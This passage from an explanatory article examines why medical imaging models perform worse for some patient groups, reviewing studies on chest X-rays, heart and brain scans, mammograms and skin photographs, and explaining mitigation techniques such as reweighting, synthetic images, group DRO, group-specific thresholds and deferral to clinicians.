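The second measurement must also add new information about the disease. Dutta and colleagues prove that an extra feature makes a group's ill and healthy patients easier to separate only if it provides information about the disease beyond what the existing features provide. A copy of the same X-ray would add nothing, and a second X-ray from the same angle might add little because the same tissue would be in the way. If the noise in B's two measurements had a correlation of 0.8, the error rate would fall only to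 24.1%.

How hard a disease is to detect therefore depends on both the patient group and the measurement, and "irreducible" means only that no model can do better with the same information. A different scan or a blood test may detect the disease just as well in group B as in group A.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The table below condenses Petersen and colleagues' list of the likely causes of a performance gap, with a diagnosis and a remedy for each.

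| Cause | Effect | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels or unrepresentative patients | Bias and misleading test results | Consult medical experts, compare labels with other health measures, collect better labels | Predict a different outcome, use training methods that allow for biased labels |
| The same image implies different risks in different groups | Bias | Balance the groups or train separate models, and see what changes | Separate models, additional measurements |
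| The model is too simple for groups whose images differ | Bias | Balance the groups or try a more flexible model | A more flexible model |
| A flexible model has few images from a group | Variance | Estimate the model's uncertainty, track each group's error as images are added | More images from the group, a simpler or more constrained model |
| The task is harder in one group | Irreducible error | Estimate the uncertainty in the data, track each group's error as images are added | Additional or different measurements, a different prediction task or patient population |

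Misdiagnosing the source of a model's error can make the error worse. For example, a more flexible model remedies one kind of bias but tends to increase variance in a group with few images. Petersen and colleagues warn that none of the diagnoses or remedies is guaranteed to work. In a summary of their paper, they call identifying root causes the largest gap in the research.

Variance is the easiest part to estimate, because a developer can retrain the model on random subsets of the data and see how much the scores change. Bias and irreducible error are much harder because both depend on the best possible model, which is usually unavailable, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out. Comparing two models is easier because the irreducible error is the same for both and cancels out. Chen and colleagues note that a developer can then estimate which model has less bias.

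Tracking a group's error as the training set grows gives a rough idea of what more data could achieve. Chen and colleagues used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. The share of high earners missed differed between men and women, and this gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The fitted curves suggested that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data, but that remainder can include bias from a badly chosen model as well as irreducible error. Such extrapolations can also be very unstable. When Rolf and colleagues used ten small pilot samples of book reviews to choose the best mix of two genres for a training set of 40,000, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost 0% to 82%.

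Uncertainty estimates are no more dependable. A common method trains several networks and compares their scores for the same image. If all of them give 0.5, the method attributes the uncertainty to the image. If half give 0 and half give 1, it attributes the uncertainty to gaps in what the networks have learned, which more training images might fill. In tests on everyday photographs, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found the two estimates so highly correlated that they measured almost the same thing.

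Network size also affects the result. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, trained networks of four sizes on the same small photographs and handwritten digits. The share of uncertainty that the method attributed to lack of knowledge fell as the networks grew, to about 20% for the largest. This is partly because the formula always attributes more than half of the uncertainty to the data when a small set of networks is very confident. A developer with a large network could therefore mistake a shortage of images for a hard task and stop collecting images that would have helped.

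Even an accurate estimate of the uncertainty in the data would measure only how uncertain the answer is given the model's inputs. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) notes that the people using a model often have information that the model was not given. A doctor who has examined the patient may be able to settle a case in which the image alone supports two diagnoses equally.

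Since it is so uncertain which source of error causes a gap between groups, it makes sense to try a remedy on a small scale first. Chen and colleagues recommend looking for kinds of patients for whom the gaps are especially large, and estimating the value of a new measurement before collecting it widely. They tested the search on a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4% of the patients. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across the groups, so a hospital could start by testing whether extra measurements or more data reduce the gap for these patients.

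## Evidence that some diagnoses are harder in some groups

If a performance gap persists after careful training, the task may be harder in one group, or the model may have a flaw that nobody has found yet. Researchers have looked for evidence of both explanations in chest X-rays, heart scans and brain scans. Most of the experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and used older networks, so their exact scores may not hold for current models.

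### Collapsed lungs in women

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise 14 diseases in ChestX-ray14. They varied the share of women in the training data from 0 to 100%, kept the number of images of each disease equal for men and women, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data. On average across the diseases, models did worse on a sex when it made up a quarter of the training data than when it made up half. Increasing its share from half to 100% brought no significant further gain.

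For pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the chest, a model trained only on women still did worse on women than on men, which suggests that under-representation is not the only problem. Ganz, Holm and Feragen (2021), in *Assessing Bias in Medical AI*, pointed out that the best model for women was the worst one for men and still did better on men than on women. Petersen and colleagues noticed the same pattern for pleural thickening, a scarring of the lining around the lungs, and saw no disease with a clear gap in the other direction.

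Ganz and colleagues suggested a physical cause. Breast tissue absorbs part of the X-ray beam, so the lower lungs behind it appear with less contrast. This explanation is less convincing for pneumothorax than for diseases of the lower lungs, because in a standing patient the leaked air usually collects at the top of the chest, above the breasts.

*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) tested the breast-tissue explanation on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. The study used one image per patient because some patients had more than 80 images and could have dominated the results. In ChestX-ray14, models detected pneumothorax better in men regardless of the share of women in the training data. In CheXpert the pattern reversed, although a difference in anatomy should have favoured the same sex in both datasets.

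The researchers then cropped the lower two-fifths off every image to remove the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. They also trained models on each dataset and tested them on patients from the other. A large gap appeared only when the test patients came from ChestX-ray14, whichever dataset the model was trained on.

These results count strongly against breast tissue as the main cause of the pneumothorax gap, but they don't rule out that the diagnosis was harder in women. The women with pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14 may have been harder cases than the men for a reason specific to that dataset, such as smaller lung collapses or poorer images. Weng and colleagues concluded only that unknown features of the datasets caused the gaps.

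One of those features may be the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) sorted images into clusters and examined the clusters on which a model did best and worst. The model gave higher scores to images with a drain, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. The table shows how many patients had a drain.

| Patients with a chest drain | Men | Women |
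|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14, with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

The extra drains make men's disease easier to spot in ChestX-ray14, but in CheXpert they make false alarms more likely in men. Both effects fit the reversal that Weng and colleagues found. When Olesen and colleagues equalised the share of drains between men and women in the CheXpert test data, the sex difference in AUROC was no longer significant.

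However, they ran this test only on CheXpert, not on ChestX-ray14, where women had done worse. The effect of drains there may also be small. If a model caught 90% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 60% of those without, the difference in drains between men and women would raise the model's sensitivity for men by only 2 percentage points.

A drain makes the diagnosis easier in the strict sense, because the best possible model would also use that information in the image. But a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed, and a model is most useful for patients who haven't been. A test set in which many patients have drains is therefore a poor guide to how hard undiagnosed cases are.

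Newer models that learn from images paired with text have the same weakness. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports that all but one of the models it covers detected pneumothorax better when a drain was visible. Lotfinia and colleagues rarely found AUROC gaps between the sexes in the models they tested, though their tests could easily have missed gaps smaller than about 0.035.

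### Heart and brain scans

The heart may be harder to outline in scans of the majority group. In *A systematic study of race and sex bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2022) trained networks to outline parts of the heart in MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Each training set contained 176 people without heart disease, and each test set contained 84. The networks were graded by Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline. Changing the share of women in the training set did not significantly change the gap in Dice score between the sexes, but changing the racial mix did affect the gap between race groups, as these median scores show.

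| Black or Asian share of training data | Black test group | White test group (with Black) | Asian test group | White test group (with Asian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.924 | 0.953 | 0.912 | 0.944 |
| 25% | 0.956 | 0.954 | 0.955 | 0.944 |
| 50% | 0.964 | 0.952 | 0.972 | 0.944 |
| 100% | 0.970 | 0.928 | 0.974 | 0.913 |

When the training set had equal numbers of people from each group, the networks outlined hearts more accurately in Black and Asian people than in white people. Scores were also lower for white people when each group had its own training set. Lee and colleagues suggest that white people's hearts vary more in shape, which would make them harder to outline.

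The evidence that some diagnoses are harder in some groups is weak. Networks trained only on white people had Dice scores of 0.953 on one white test group and 0.944 on the other. That difference is about half the 0.017 gap between Black and white people when each group had its own network. The heart volumes and pumping measurements calculated from the outlines showed no clear trend matching the Dice scores.

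The table also shows why equal scores are a poor target. A developer who wanted equal Dice scores would stop at 25% Black people in the training data. Increasing their share to 50% raises the score for Black people from 0.956 to 0.964 and lowers the score for white people by only 0.002.

Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, later looked for the source of the race gap in scans of 436 Black and white people matched for age and sex. A network could recognise race from the scans with 96% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 55% when the researchers cropped the images tightly around the heart. The network had relied mostly on areas outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin, and on scanner artefacts. Cropping also narrowed but did not close the gap in outlining. Part of that gap therefore seems to come from areas of the image outside the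 heart, though white people's hearts may still vary more in shape.

Alzheimer's disease may be harder to detect in men's brain scans than in women's. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) trained a network on scans from equal numbers of women and men of similar ages. Its AUROC was 0.950 for women and 0.862 for men. The women with Alzheimer's did not have clearly worse symptoms than the men with the disease, so a difference in severity does not obviously explain the gap.

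The study's 50 training runs can make the gap look more certain than it is, because each test set included only 18 people with Alzheimer's and the same people appeared in several test sets.

*Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (Petersen, Feragen and colleagues, 2022) reports the Alzheimer's experiment mentioned earlier, in which more women in the training data slightly helped both sexes. The researchers varied the share of women from 0 to 100% while keeping the total at 379 people. The benefit was statistically significant only when the network predicted which patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's within five years, a harder task that it had not trained on.

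A simpler model that used only age and three brain measurements performed about the same whatever the share of women. It outperformed the network, and both tended to do better on women than on men.

The researchers suggest that women may show symptoms with less brain damage than men, so doctors diagnose them at an earlier stage. Women's scans might then be more useful for training a network to recognise early disease. This doesn't easily explain why the models also did better on women, since less damage should be harder to see. Both Alzheimer's studies used the same American database, so the gap may be specific to that database, as the pneumothorax gap seems to have been specific to ChestX-ray14.

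### Dense breasts, body fat and late diagnosis

The evidence that a diagnosis is harder in some groups is stronger when the obstacle is visible in the image. On a mammogram, fat looks dark, while both tumours and glandular tissue look white. A dense breast contains a lot of glandular tissue, which can hide a tumour from both radiologists and models, so some screening programmes offer extra imaging. Dense breasts are more common in younger women, so even the best possible model could miss a larger share of their cancers. The similar results of AI and human readers in the 2026 breast-screening study do not rule this out.

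Ultrasound has a similar problem, because body fat weakens and scatters the sound before it reaches the organs. Petersen and colleagues give abdominal ultrasound in people with obesity as an example of a noisier input. They distinguish this from causes of disease that the input does not show. Hormone levels matter for many diagnoses and fluctuate more in women, so diagnosing women may be harder for a model without hormone measurements. Older patients more often have several diseases at once, which can also make prediction harder. Petersen and colleagues give no figures for how much any of these factors affects a model.

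Ferrante and Echeveste warn that late diagnosis in groups with poor access to care can make their cases easier to detect. Suppose a model catches 95% of advanced cancers in both groups, but 60% of early cancers in group A and only 45% in group B. If 30% of A's cancers and 70% of B's are advanced, the model's sensitivity is 70.5% in A and 80% in B.

Group B appears better served, but the model is worse at finding its early cancers, which are usually the most treatable. If access improved and B's patients came to hospital as early as A's, sensitivity in B would fall to 60%. An auditor could discover this by comparing patients at the same stage of disease.

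### Images that experts also misread

Researchers can also look for difficulty by checking whether experts struggle with the same images as the models. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of network to classify skin lesions in magnified photographs. All five misclassified the same 823 images. The researchers would have expected no more than about three if each network's errors had fallen at random.

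Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Their diagnoses were right 29.6% of the time for the difficult images and 66.2% for the others. They also agreed less with one another about the difficult images. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, their majority diagnosis was wrong in all 14 difficult cases.

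Wrong labels probably don't explain much of this. The researchers traced the label source for 254 of the difficult images, and laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed 245 of those labels. Poor image quality explains some of the errors, since the dermatologists found 18 of the 270 images too blurred or otherwise inadequate, and such images were more common in the difficult set. The comparison exaggerates the contrast because the 80 other images were easy for every network. Even so, the dermatologists' errors are good evidence that the networks' failures were not just an artifact of their shared training data.

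The study compared images, not groups of patients, so it does not show that skin cancer is harder to diagnose in any group. Cino and colleagues note that doctors tend to be more accurate on the skin types they know best, so applying the study's method to groups would require care. If dermatologists and models both did worse on dark skin, the reason could be that both had learned mainly from light skin.

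### What would show that a gap reflects difficulty

Disproving that a gap is irreducible is much easier than proving it. A group's irreducible error cannot be higher than the error of the best model anyone has built for that group, but it could be much lower. If someone improves the model, at least some of the error was avoidable, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the diagnosis is harder in that group. Petersen and colleagues cite work by Daneshjou and colleagues, who greatly reduced the gaps between skin colours in dermatology models by training them further on varied images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Before that work, someone might have concluded that skin disease is inherently harder to recognise on dark skin.

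To show convincingly that a diagnosis is harder in one group, researchers would need to find that the performance gap persists when the model has plenty of training images from that group and reliable labels for everyone. The gap should favour the same group at different hospitals when patients at the same stage of disease are compared. It should also shrink when researchers remove the suspected obstacle, for instance by adding a scan that shows the hidden tissue.

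The pneumothorax gap fails two of these tests, because it changed direction between datasets and remained after the breasts were removed from the images. The heart and brain studies each used a single database, so nobody knows whether their gaps would appear elsewhere. Breast density is the best-supported example of a harder diagnosis, since the obstacle is visible on the mammogram and radiologists face it too.

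### Whether difficulty excuses a gap

In 2021, when breast tissue still seemed a good explanation for the pneumothorax gap, Ganz and colleagues asked whether a gap with a biological cause is unfair at all. One could argue that it is just bad luck for women, because the developers meant well and took steps to ensure equality, and the gap does not come from discrimination or a biased sample.

The opposing argument is that men still get better treatment and live longer, healthier lives, whatever the cause. People often accept a duty to compensate for natural disadvantages, and society could do so here by paying for better ways to diagnose women, such as a different kind of scan. Ganz and colleagues leave the question open, but point out that a better method may still not produce equality, because it might help men just as much.

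They compare this with depression, where the gap has partly social causes. In one study they cite, men, but not women, answered depression questionnaires differently if they expected a diagnosis to lead to substantial treatment. In another, the measured rate of depression among men changed when the criteria included aggressive behaviour. A model trained on existing diagnoses would therefore probably miss more depression in men. Society can change diagnostic criteria and attitudes to treatment but not anatomy, which may make this gap harder to excuse. But a developer alone can do little about either anatomical or social causes.

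When a diagnosis is harder in some groups, that excuses a developer more than a health system, because the health system chooses which test the model reads and could pay for another. Accepting this excuse early is also risky. A hospital that had blamed breast tissue for the pneumothorax gap in 2021, for example, would have had little reason to look for chest drains.

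## How the main mitigation techniques work

Developers can try to close a performance gap by changing the training images, the quantity that training minimises, or how a hospital uses the finished model's scores. They can also train a separate model for each group. Most of these techniques add no information about the patient being diagnosed, so they can reduce the bias and variance in a group's error but not the irreducible part.

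Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as a score moves away from the correct label. The usual loss is −ln(s) for an ill patient and −ln(1 − s) for a healthy one, where s is the score. An ill patient who scores 0.8 adds a loss of 0.22, and one who scores 0.1 adds 2.30. In the formulas below, L(A) and L(B) are the average losses for groups A and B, where A is the better-served group.

### Collecting, resampling and reweighting images

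Collecting more images from the worse-served group mainly reduces variance. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, consider this one of the most promising options, along with balancing the data and checking for biased labels. The new images won't help if they have the same labelling errors as the old ones or show too little of the disease.

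Ferrante and Echeveste advise developers to check that each group, including combinations such as Black women, has enough examples of each disease. This is hard to do thoroughly because two sexes, four race groups, three age bands and 14 diseases make 336 combinations to fill.

Resampling uses a small group's existing images more often during training, and reweighting multiplies their losses. A common choice of weights makes every group count equally:

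loss = (1/N) Σ wᵢℓᵢ, with wᵢ = N / (G × nᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on image i, N is the number of images, G is the number of groups, and nᵢ is the number of images in image i's group. If 950 of 1,000 images come from group A and 50 from group B, each image from A gets a weight of 0.53 and each image from B a weight of 10.

Weighting groups equally helps a small group when one model has to compromise between groups. In the earlier example of a shadow that meant a 20% risk of disease in group A and an 80% risk in group B, the best single score was 0.26. With equal weights, the best score is 0.5, which is 30 percentage points too low for B instead of 54, but 30 points too high for A instead of 6.

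However, reweighting adds no new patients. The weighted average over the 1,000 images is about as noisy as an unweighted average over 190, because 50 images carry half the weight. A large network may also memorise those 50 images. Its loss on them is then close to zero, so multiplying that loss by ten has little effect, even if the model still fails on new patients from group B.

Training usually processes images in small batches. If a group makes up 5% of the images, a random batch of 32 has a 19% chance of including none from that group. Ferrante and Echeveste warn that such variation between batches makes learning less stable for small groups, so they recommend balancing the batches too where possible.

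### Synthetic images

*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) points out that resampling and reweighting cannot help a group with no images. An image generator might help by producing synthetic ones. The usual type is a diffusion model, which learns to estimate the random noise that developers add to real images. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step. A label or a text prompt, such as "55-year-old man with pneumonia", guides what the image shows.

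Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used this approach in three steps:

1. They trained a diffusion model on labelled images and, where available, unlabelled ones. They gave it each image's diagnosis and sometimes also a trait such as the patient's sex.
2. They generated new images, with equal numbers for each value of the trait and the original share of each disease.
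3. They trained a diagnostic model on the real and synthetic images together.

Researchers tested training with synthetic images on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs. For models trained on CheXpert and tested on ChestX-ray14, adding synthetic images raised average AUROC by 5.2% and reduced the performance gap between the sexes by 44.6%. The X-ray generator received only the diagnosis, not the patient's sex, so the smaller gap probably comes from greater variety in the images rather than from balancing the sexes.

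For skin photographs, the researchers used at most 100 training images from the under-represented sex. Synthetic images raised sensitivity for three skin cancers by 27.3% on patients from the original population and by 63.5% on an Australian dataset. Oversampling the under-represented sex helped less. But the model that generated the synthetic images had also trained on unlabelled Australian images, so part of its advantage may come from that extra data.

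The measured improvement also depends on the baseline. On tissue slides from a new hospital, synthetic images combined with random colour changes raised accuracy by 48.5% over a model trained with neither, but by only 3.2% over a model trained with colour changes alone.

A newer study, *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025), suggests keeping synthetic and real images separate. The team trained a generator on 68,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and their reports, then generated images from each report for every combination of two sexes and four race groups. This produced 565,154 synthetic images, including 97,903 of Asian patients, for whom they had only 2,452 real images. The table compares the AUROC of disease models trained in different ways.

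| Training images | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Synthetic only | 0.756 | 0.702 |
| Real and synthetic mixed | 0.770 | 0.696 |
| Synthetic first, then real | 0.798 | 0.726 |

Training on synthetic images first also reduced the gap in underdiagnosis, but only by 19.3%. Generating and checking the images took 360 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Smaller projects can adapt an existing generator with fewer computing resources. Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, adjusted only about 2.4 million of a generator's 860 million parameters, which cut the memory needed from 24 to 8 gigabytes.

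Synthetic images mainly address variance. They can help a small group if the generator combines the disease's appearance in other groups with the small group's healthy anatomy. This works only if the disease looks much the same in the small group as in the others. Ktena and colleagues warn that a generator may produce a narrow range of images for a rare group, or images that don't show the intended disease, which would train the diagnostic model to make confident mistakes.

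Checking the images is also difficult. Moroianu and colleagues discarded images in which separate networks did not recognise the requested sex, race or age. They lost 9.4% of their prompts this way, nearly all because the networks did not recognise the requested race. Such a filter may keep the most typical-looking images and remove some of the variety that small groups already lack.

*FairGen* (2026), which combines resampling with physicians' preferences about the generated images, reports fairness gains of 95.9% for skin images, 80.0% for chest X-rays and 35.2% for MRI. These percentages combine several fairness measures, so they do not show how much diagnostic accuracy improved for each group.

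Synthetic images may also help test a model on groups with few real test patients. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) found that five minority groups ranked in the same order by model performance on synthetic lung scans as on a large real test set. Five groups are too few to show that this works in general.

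### A fairness penalty in the loss

Developers can also add the gap itself to the quantity that training minimises:

objective = average loss + λ × |L(A) − L(B)|

The number λ determines how much average performance the developer will give up for a smaller gap. The penalty can use a different gap, such as the difference in false positive rates, but training requires a measure that changes smoothly with the scores. Sensitivity jumps whenever an ill patient's score crosses the threshold, so a developer might compare the average scores of each group's ill patients instead.

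AUROC has the same problem, because it counts correctly ordered pairs of patients. Zubair, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MultiFair*, replace it with a smooth approximation for each group:

approximate AUROC = 1 − average of ln(1 + e^−(p − n))

The average covers every pair of one ill patient (score p) and one healthy patient (score n). It falls as the ill patients' scores rise above the healthy patients'. Because a batch contains few patients from each group, the method keeps a running average over many batches.

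A penalty on the gap in loss between groups A and B can reduce bias against B by shifting a shared model's trade-off between the groups in B's favour. It typically fails when training shrinks the gap by making the model worse for A instead. Suppose the groups are equally large, and the losses are L(A) = 0.2 and L(B) = 0.4. Raising L(A) to 0.3 increases the average loss by 0.05 and reduces the gap by 0.1, so the objective improves whenever the penalty's weight, λ, is above 0.5, although no patient benefits. If the images show too little of the disease for L(B) to fall, raising L(A) is the only way to shrink the gap.

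The penalty also depends on the training images. A network that has memorised them has almost no loss in either group, and so almost no penalty, however large the gap between the groups is for new patients.

### Removing group information

If a model can't tell which group a patient belongs to, it can't use the group as a shortcut. Adversarial training aims to achieve this with three networks. An encoder condenses the image into a list of numbers, called the representation. A classifier predicts the disease from the representation, and an adversary predicts the patient's group from it. Training alternates between two goals:

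- The adversary minimises the group loss.
- The encoder and classifier minimise the disease loss − λ × the group loss.

Because of the minus sign, training changes the encoder to make the adversary's predictions worse. If the method succeeds completely, the adversary does no better than chance and the representation is the same on average for every group.

Petersen and colleagues object that a good diagnostic model may need group information. If the representations have the same distribution in both groups, so do the scores, and the model flags the same share of patients in each group (demographic parity). It must then make mistakes if the disease is more common in one group. Petersen and colleagues cite a proof by Zhao and Gordon that the two groups' error rates then add up to at least the difference in disease prevalence. If 20% of group A and 10% of group B are ill, the two error rates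 must add up to at least 10 percentage points.

In a simulation with randomly chosen disease rates, Petersen and colleagues found that the correct diagnoses alone revealed a patient's group more accurately as they added diseases. If a model diagnoses many diseases well, its diagnoses will therefore reveal something about a patient's group, even if the model never uses that information. A correct outline of an organ can also reveal a patient's age or sex.

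A milder version requires the representations to match only among patients with the same diagnosis. This allows for the disease being more common in one group, and it implies equalised odds. But patients with the same diagnosis can differ in severity. If most ill patients in group A have severe disease and most in group B have mild disease, the encoder has to give some severe cases in A the same representation as mild cases in B. The model will then treat similar patients differently because of their group, which the method was meant to prevent.

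The milder version also conflicts with calibration. If breast tissue or fat obscures more images in one group, a good model should give less confident scores for that group. Matching the representations removes that difference. Petersen and colleagues note that a developer who wants equal error rates can pursue them directly, without this extra restriction.

Another approach is to require that a model's score stay the same if only the patient's sex changed. It is unclear what this would mean for a chest X-ray, because changing a woman's image into a man's could involve altering the shape of the torso, the breast tissue, the size of the organs and the way the disease appears. Someone would have to decide which of these differences the model may use.

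*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that models use protected traits as shortcuts, which leads to unfairness. Removing these shortcuts narrowed the gaps between groups without reducing performance on patients similar to those in the training data. But the fairness gains did not carry over to new settings, and some other clinically important measures got worse.

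The two positions are more compatible than they appear. Petersen and colleagues argue against strict removal, but they accept that discouraging a model from encoding group information more strongly than necessary may help, and they recommend testing for shortcuts. In the artificial brain scans from Stanley and colleagues, for example, the group marker had no medical meaning, so a model would lose no useful information by ignoring it. Where disease rates or anatomy differ between groups, strict removal is hard to justify for diagnosis.

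### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

objective = max(L(A), L(B))

The usual algorithm gives each group a weight, and the weights add up to 1. After each batch, it multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × the group's loss), rescales the weights to add up to 1 again, and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. The number η controls how fast the weights change. If both groups start at 0.5, η is 1, group A's loss is 0.2 and group B's loss is 0.6, the new weights are 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B. Group B's weight keeps growing as long as its loss is higher than group A's.

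Unlike a penalty on the gap between groups, the group DRO objective never improves because group A's loss has risen. Group DRO can reduce bias against group B, but it may greatly increase group A's loss. Suppose that 90% of patients belong to A, and that one model has losses of 0.20 for A and 0.40 for B, while another has losses of 0.30 and 0.35. Group DRO selects the second model because its higher group loss is 0.35 rather than 0.40, although the average loss rises from 0.22 to 0.305.

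A harder task in group B causes a different problem. If no model can reduce L(B) below 0.40, the objective can't fall below 0.40 either, and a model that reaches this limit scores the same whether L(A) is 0.20 or 0.39. Nearly all the weight stays on B, so the objective does little to prevent the model from getting worse for A. Wrong labels can have the same effect, because a group with many of them will have a high loss that training can reduce only by learning the errors.

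Memorisation is also a problem for group DRO. When a large network fits every training image, no group has a high training loss, so the method has nothing to correct. Developers therefore usually combine group DRO with strong regularisation or early stopping.

### Group-specific thresholds

A hospital that gives each group its own threshold has to set it using past patients' scores. For a sensitivity of 80%, it sets the threshold so that 80% of the patients in the group who are known to be ill score at or above it. With 25 such patients, the resulting sensitivity has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

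The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If the scores match real probabilities, the threshold that minimises the total harm is:

threshold = harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

A hospital that considers a miss nine times as harmful as a false alarm should flag every patient with a risk of at least 10%. The same threshold applies to both groups, even if the model's sensitivity differs between them because one has more doubtful cases.

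Separate thresholds are most useful when the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups. If patients in group B with a 10% risk typically score 0.06, a threshold of 0.06 for B and 0.10 for A treats patients with the same risk alike. If the scores are calibrated in both groups, lowering B's threshold to equalise sensitivity means ordering follow-up tests for B's patients at a lower risk than for A's. A hospital might still choose this, but it will cause more harm in group B by the hospital's own estimate of the harms of missed disease and unnecessary follow-up tests.

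Separate thresholds also require the hospital to assign every patient to a group. Petersen and colleagues warn that categories such as race and gender are largely social and fit some patients badly, including mixed-race and nonbinary people. A model that learns the relevant physical differences directly from the image could treat those differences as matters of degree. It is still unclear whether models do this reliably.

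### Deferring uncertain cases to a clinician

A hospital can also let the model decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a clinician. If misses and false alarms are equally harmful and the scores are calibrated, the model's chance of being wrong about a patient with score s is the smaller of s and 1 − s. Deferring the patient is worthwhile when:

min(s, 1 − s) > e + c

Here e is the clinician's chance of being wrong about such a patient, and c is the increase in error that the hospital would accept to save the clinician's time. If e + c is 0.2, the hospital defers patients who score between 0.2 and 0.8.

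The earlier example of an image feature that is noisier in group B shows how this could help a group with a harder task. The table is based on the assumption that clinicians are wrong about 10% of the patients they receive.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the model alone | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| Patients deferred | 33% | 60% |
| All patients whom the model still misjudges | 4.5% | 4.4% |
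| Total error rate with deferral | 7.9% | 10.4% |

Deferral benefits both groups and narrows the gap because the clinician can use information that the image does not contain, such as symptoms, earlier scans or a physical examination. It is therefore one of the few techniques here that can reduce the error that is irreducible from the image alone. However, if deferred patients wait longer for a result, group B will have most of the extra waiting.

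Deferral fails when the model is wrong but its confidence score is high, because those patients never reach a clinician. This is a particular risk for small groups, whose scores may be poorly calibrated. Deferral also depends on clinicians doing better than the model on the cases they receive, which isn't guaranteed. In the study by Cino and colleagues, dermatologists misdiagnosed most of the difficult skin images.

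### Separate models for each group

Training a separate model on each group's own images leaves each model with less data. *Rethinking fairness in medical imaging* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SPARE, a method that trains each group's model on images from all groups and gives more weight to the most useful ones.

Experiments with Fitzpatrick-17k, a collection of 16,577 skin photographs of 114 conditions across six skin types, illustrate the difficulty of choosing training images. A model tested on light skin (types 1 to 3) did best when its training images also included type 4, but adding types 5 and 6 made it perform worse. For dark skin (types 4 to 6), training only on light skin worked better than training only on dark skin, probably because there were many more images of light skin.

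To train a model for group A, SPARE follows these steps:

1. Train one network to diagnose patients in group A, and another to predict which group an image comes from.
2. For each image from either group, find the smallest change that would alter the first network's diagnosis. The size of this change is the distance d₁.
3. Find the smallest change that would make the second network assign the image to group A. This is the distance d₂, which is zero if the network already assigns the image to A.
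4. Combine the two distances as d = αd₁ + (1 − α)d₂, and give the image the weight w = e^−d.
5. Train the final model for group A on all the images with these weights.

An image with a small d₁ is close to the line between two diagnoses, where it can help to refine the model. One with a small d₂ resembles the images of group A. With α at 0.5, an image with distances of 0.3 and 0.5 gets a weight of 0.67, and one with distances of 1 and 2 gets 0.22. In tests, similarity to the group mattered more than closeness to another diagnosis, but using both worked best.

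Xu and colleagues tested SPARE on Fitzpatrick-17k and on ISIC 2019, which has 25,331 images of skin lesions in eight categories. The table gives F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset and group | One shared model | Separate models, own group's images only | SPARE, about half the layers shared | SPARE, fully separate |
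|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019, younger | 0.743 | 0.749 | 0.771 | 0.780 |
| ISIC 2019, older | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.785 | 0.796 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k, dark skin | 0.490 | 0.492 | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k, light skin | 0.449 | 0.453 | 0.479 | 0.488 |

SPARE improved performance for all four groups, and did so again when the researchers repeated the test with a different network. On ISIC 2019, both age groups gained almost 0.04 in F1, while the gap between them barely changed, from 0.015 to 0.016. On Fitzpatrick-17k, patients with dark skin were the better-served group, even though they had fewer images.

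The results are averages of only three training runs, and the tables give no margins of error. In testing, the researchers also used the model for each patient's own group. In practice, a hospital would have to know the group or use a network to predict it, and a wrong prediction would send the patient to the wrong model.

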